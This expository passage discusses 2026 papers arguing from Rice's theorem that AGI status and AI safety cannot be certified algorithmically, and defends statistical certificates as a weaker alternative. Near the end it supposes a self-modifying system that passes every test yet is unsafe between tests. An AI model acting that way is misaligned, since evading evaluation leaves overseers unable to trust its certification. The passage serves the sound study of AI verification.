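Two papers from 2026 make the broader objection that certifying AGI or its safety is mathematically impossible. Both draw on Rice's theorem, which concerns questions about what a program does rather than how its code is written. No algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program unless the answer is the same for all programs.

No algorithm can always tell whether a program is safe. Suppose one could. Take any program $H$ and write a new one that runs $H$ and then, if $H$ finishes, does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when $H$ finishes, so the algorithm could determine whether any program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

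In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a performance measure and a resource budget, and argues that the term is undefined without these. He proves that under this definition no computable procedure, including one the system runs on itself, can certify all the systems that qualify and only those. He also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can make a system lose its AGI status.

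Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. Even if a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine for every such system whether it will still be safe after its next modification. Using a second AGI to check doesn't help, because that system would need verifying too. A single finite system can in principle be checked, although the calculation may take impractically long, but no algorithm can certify safety across all finite systems.

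A statistical certificate is a much weaker guarantee than the ones these proofs rule out. It covers one system on one distribution, may be wrong up to 5% of the time, and may reject systems that deserve to pass. Evaluators run the system on sampled tasks, stop it at a time limit and count the outcomes, so they don't have to predict its behavior from its code. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that verifying one fixed system at one moment is possible in principle.

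The two sides also define "safe" differently. In Gumbau Mezquita's framework, a single violation on any possible input makes a system unsafe, so no finite test can show that a system is safe. A certificate with a threshold of one in 1,000 requires only that violations be rare. Random sampling can provide evidence of that however strange the system's code is, as long as the developer freezes the system before the evaluators draw the tasks.

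Majumdar's fragility result is a more practical warning, but how serious it is depends on what counts as a small change. If 1% of the tasks are replaced, the average success rate can fall by at most one percentage point, so a system that clears the threshold by two points still qualifies. If "small" means that each new task closely resembles an old one, the success rate could collapse, because a system may handle one version of a task and fail on a nearly identical one. A certificate therefore has to name the task distribution it covers, and it guarantees nothing about use outside that distribution.

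The reply is weakest for systems that keep changing. Testing one version gives no bound on the failure rate of later versions, so a system that rewrites itself after each test could pass every test and still be unsafe between them. A certifier could require the system to return to its tested state before every task, but that would prevent it from storing new long-term memories, one of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues require of an AGI.
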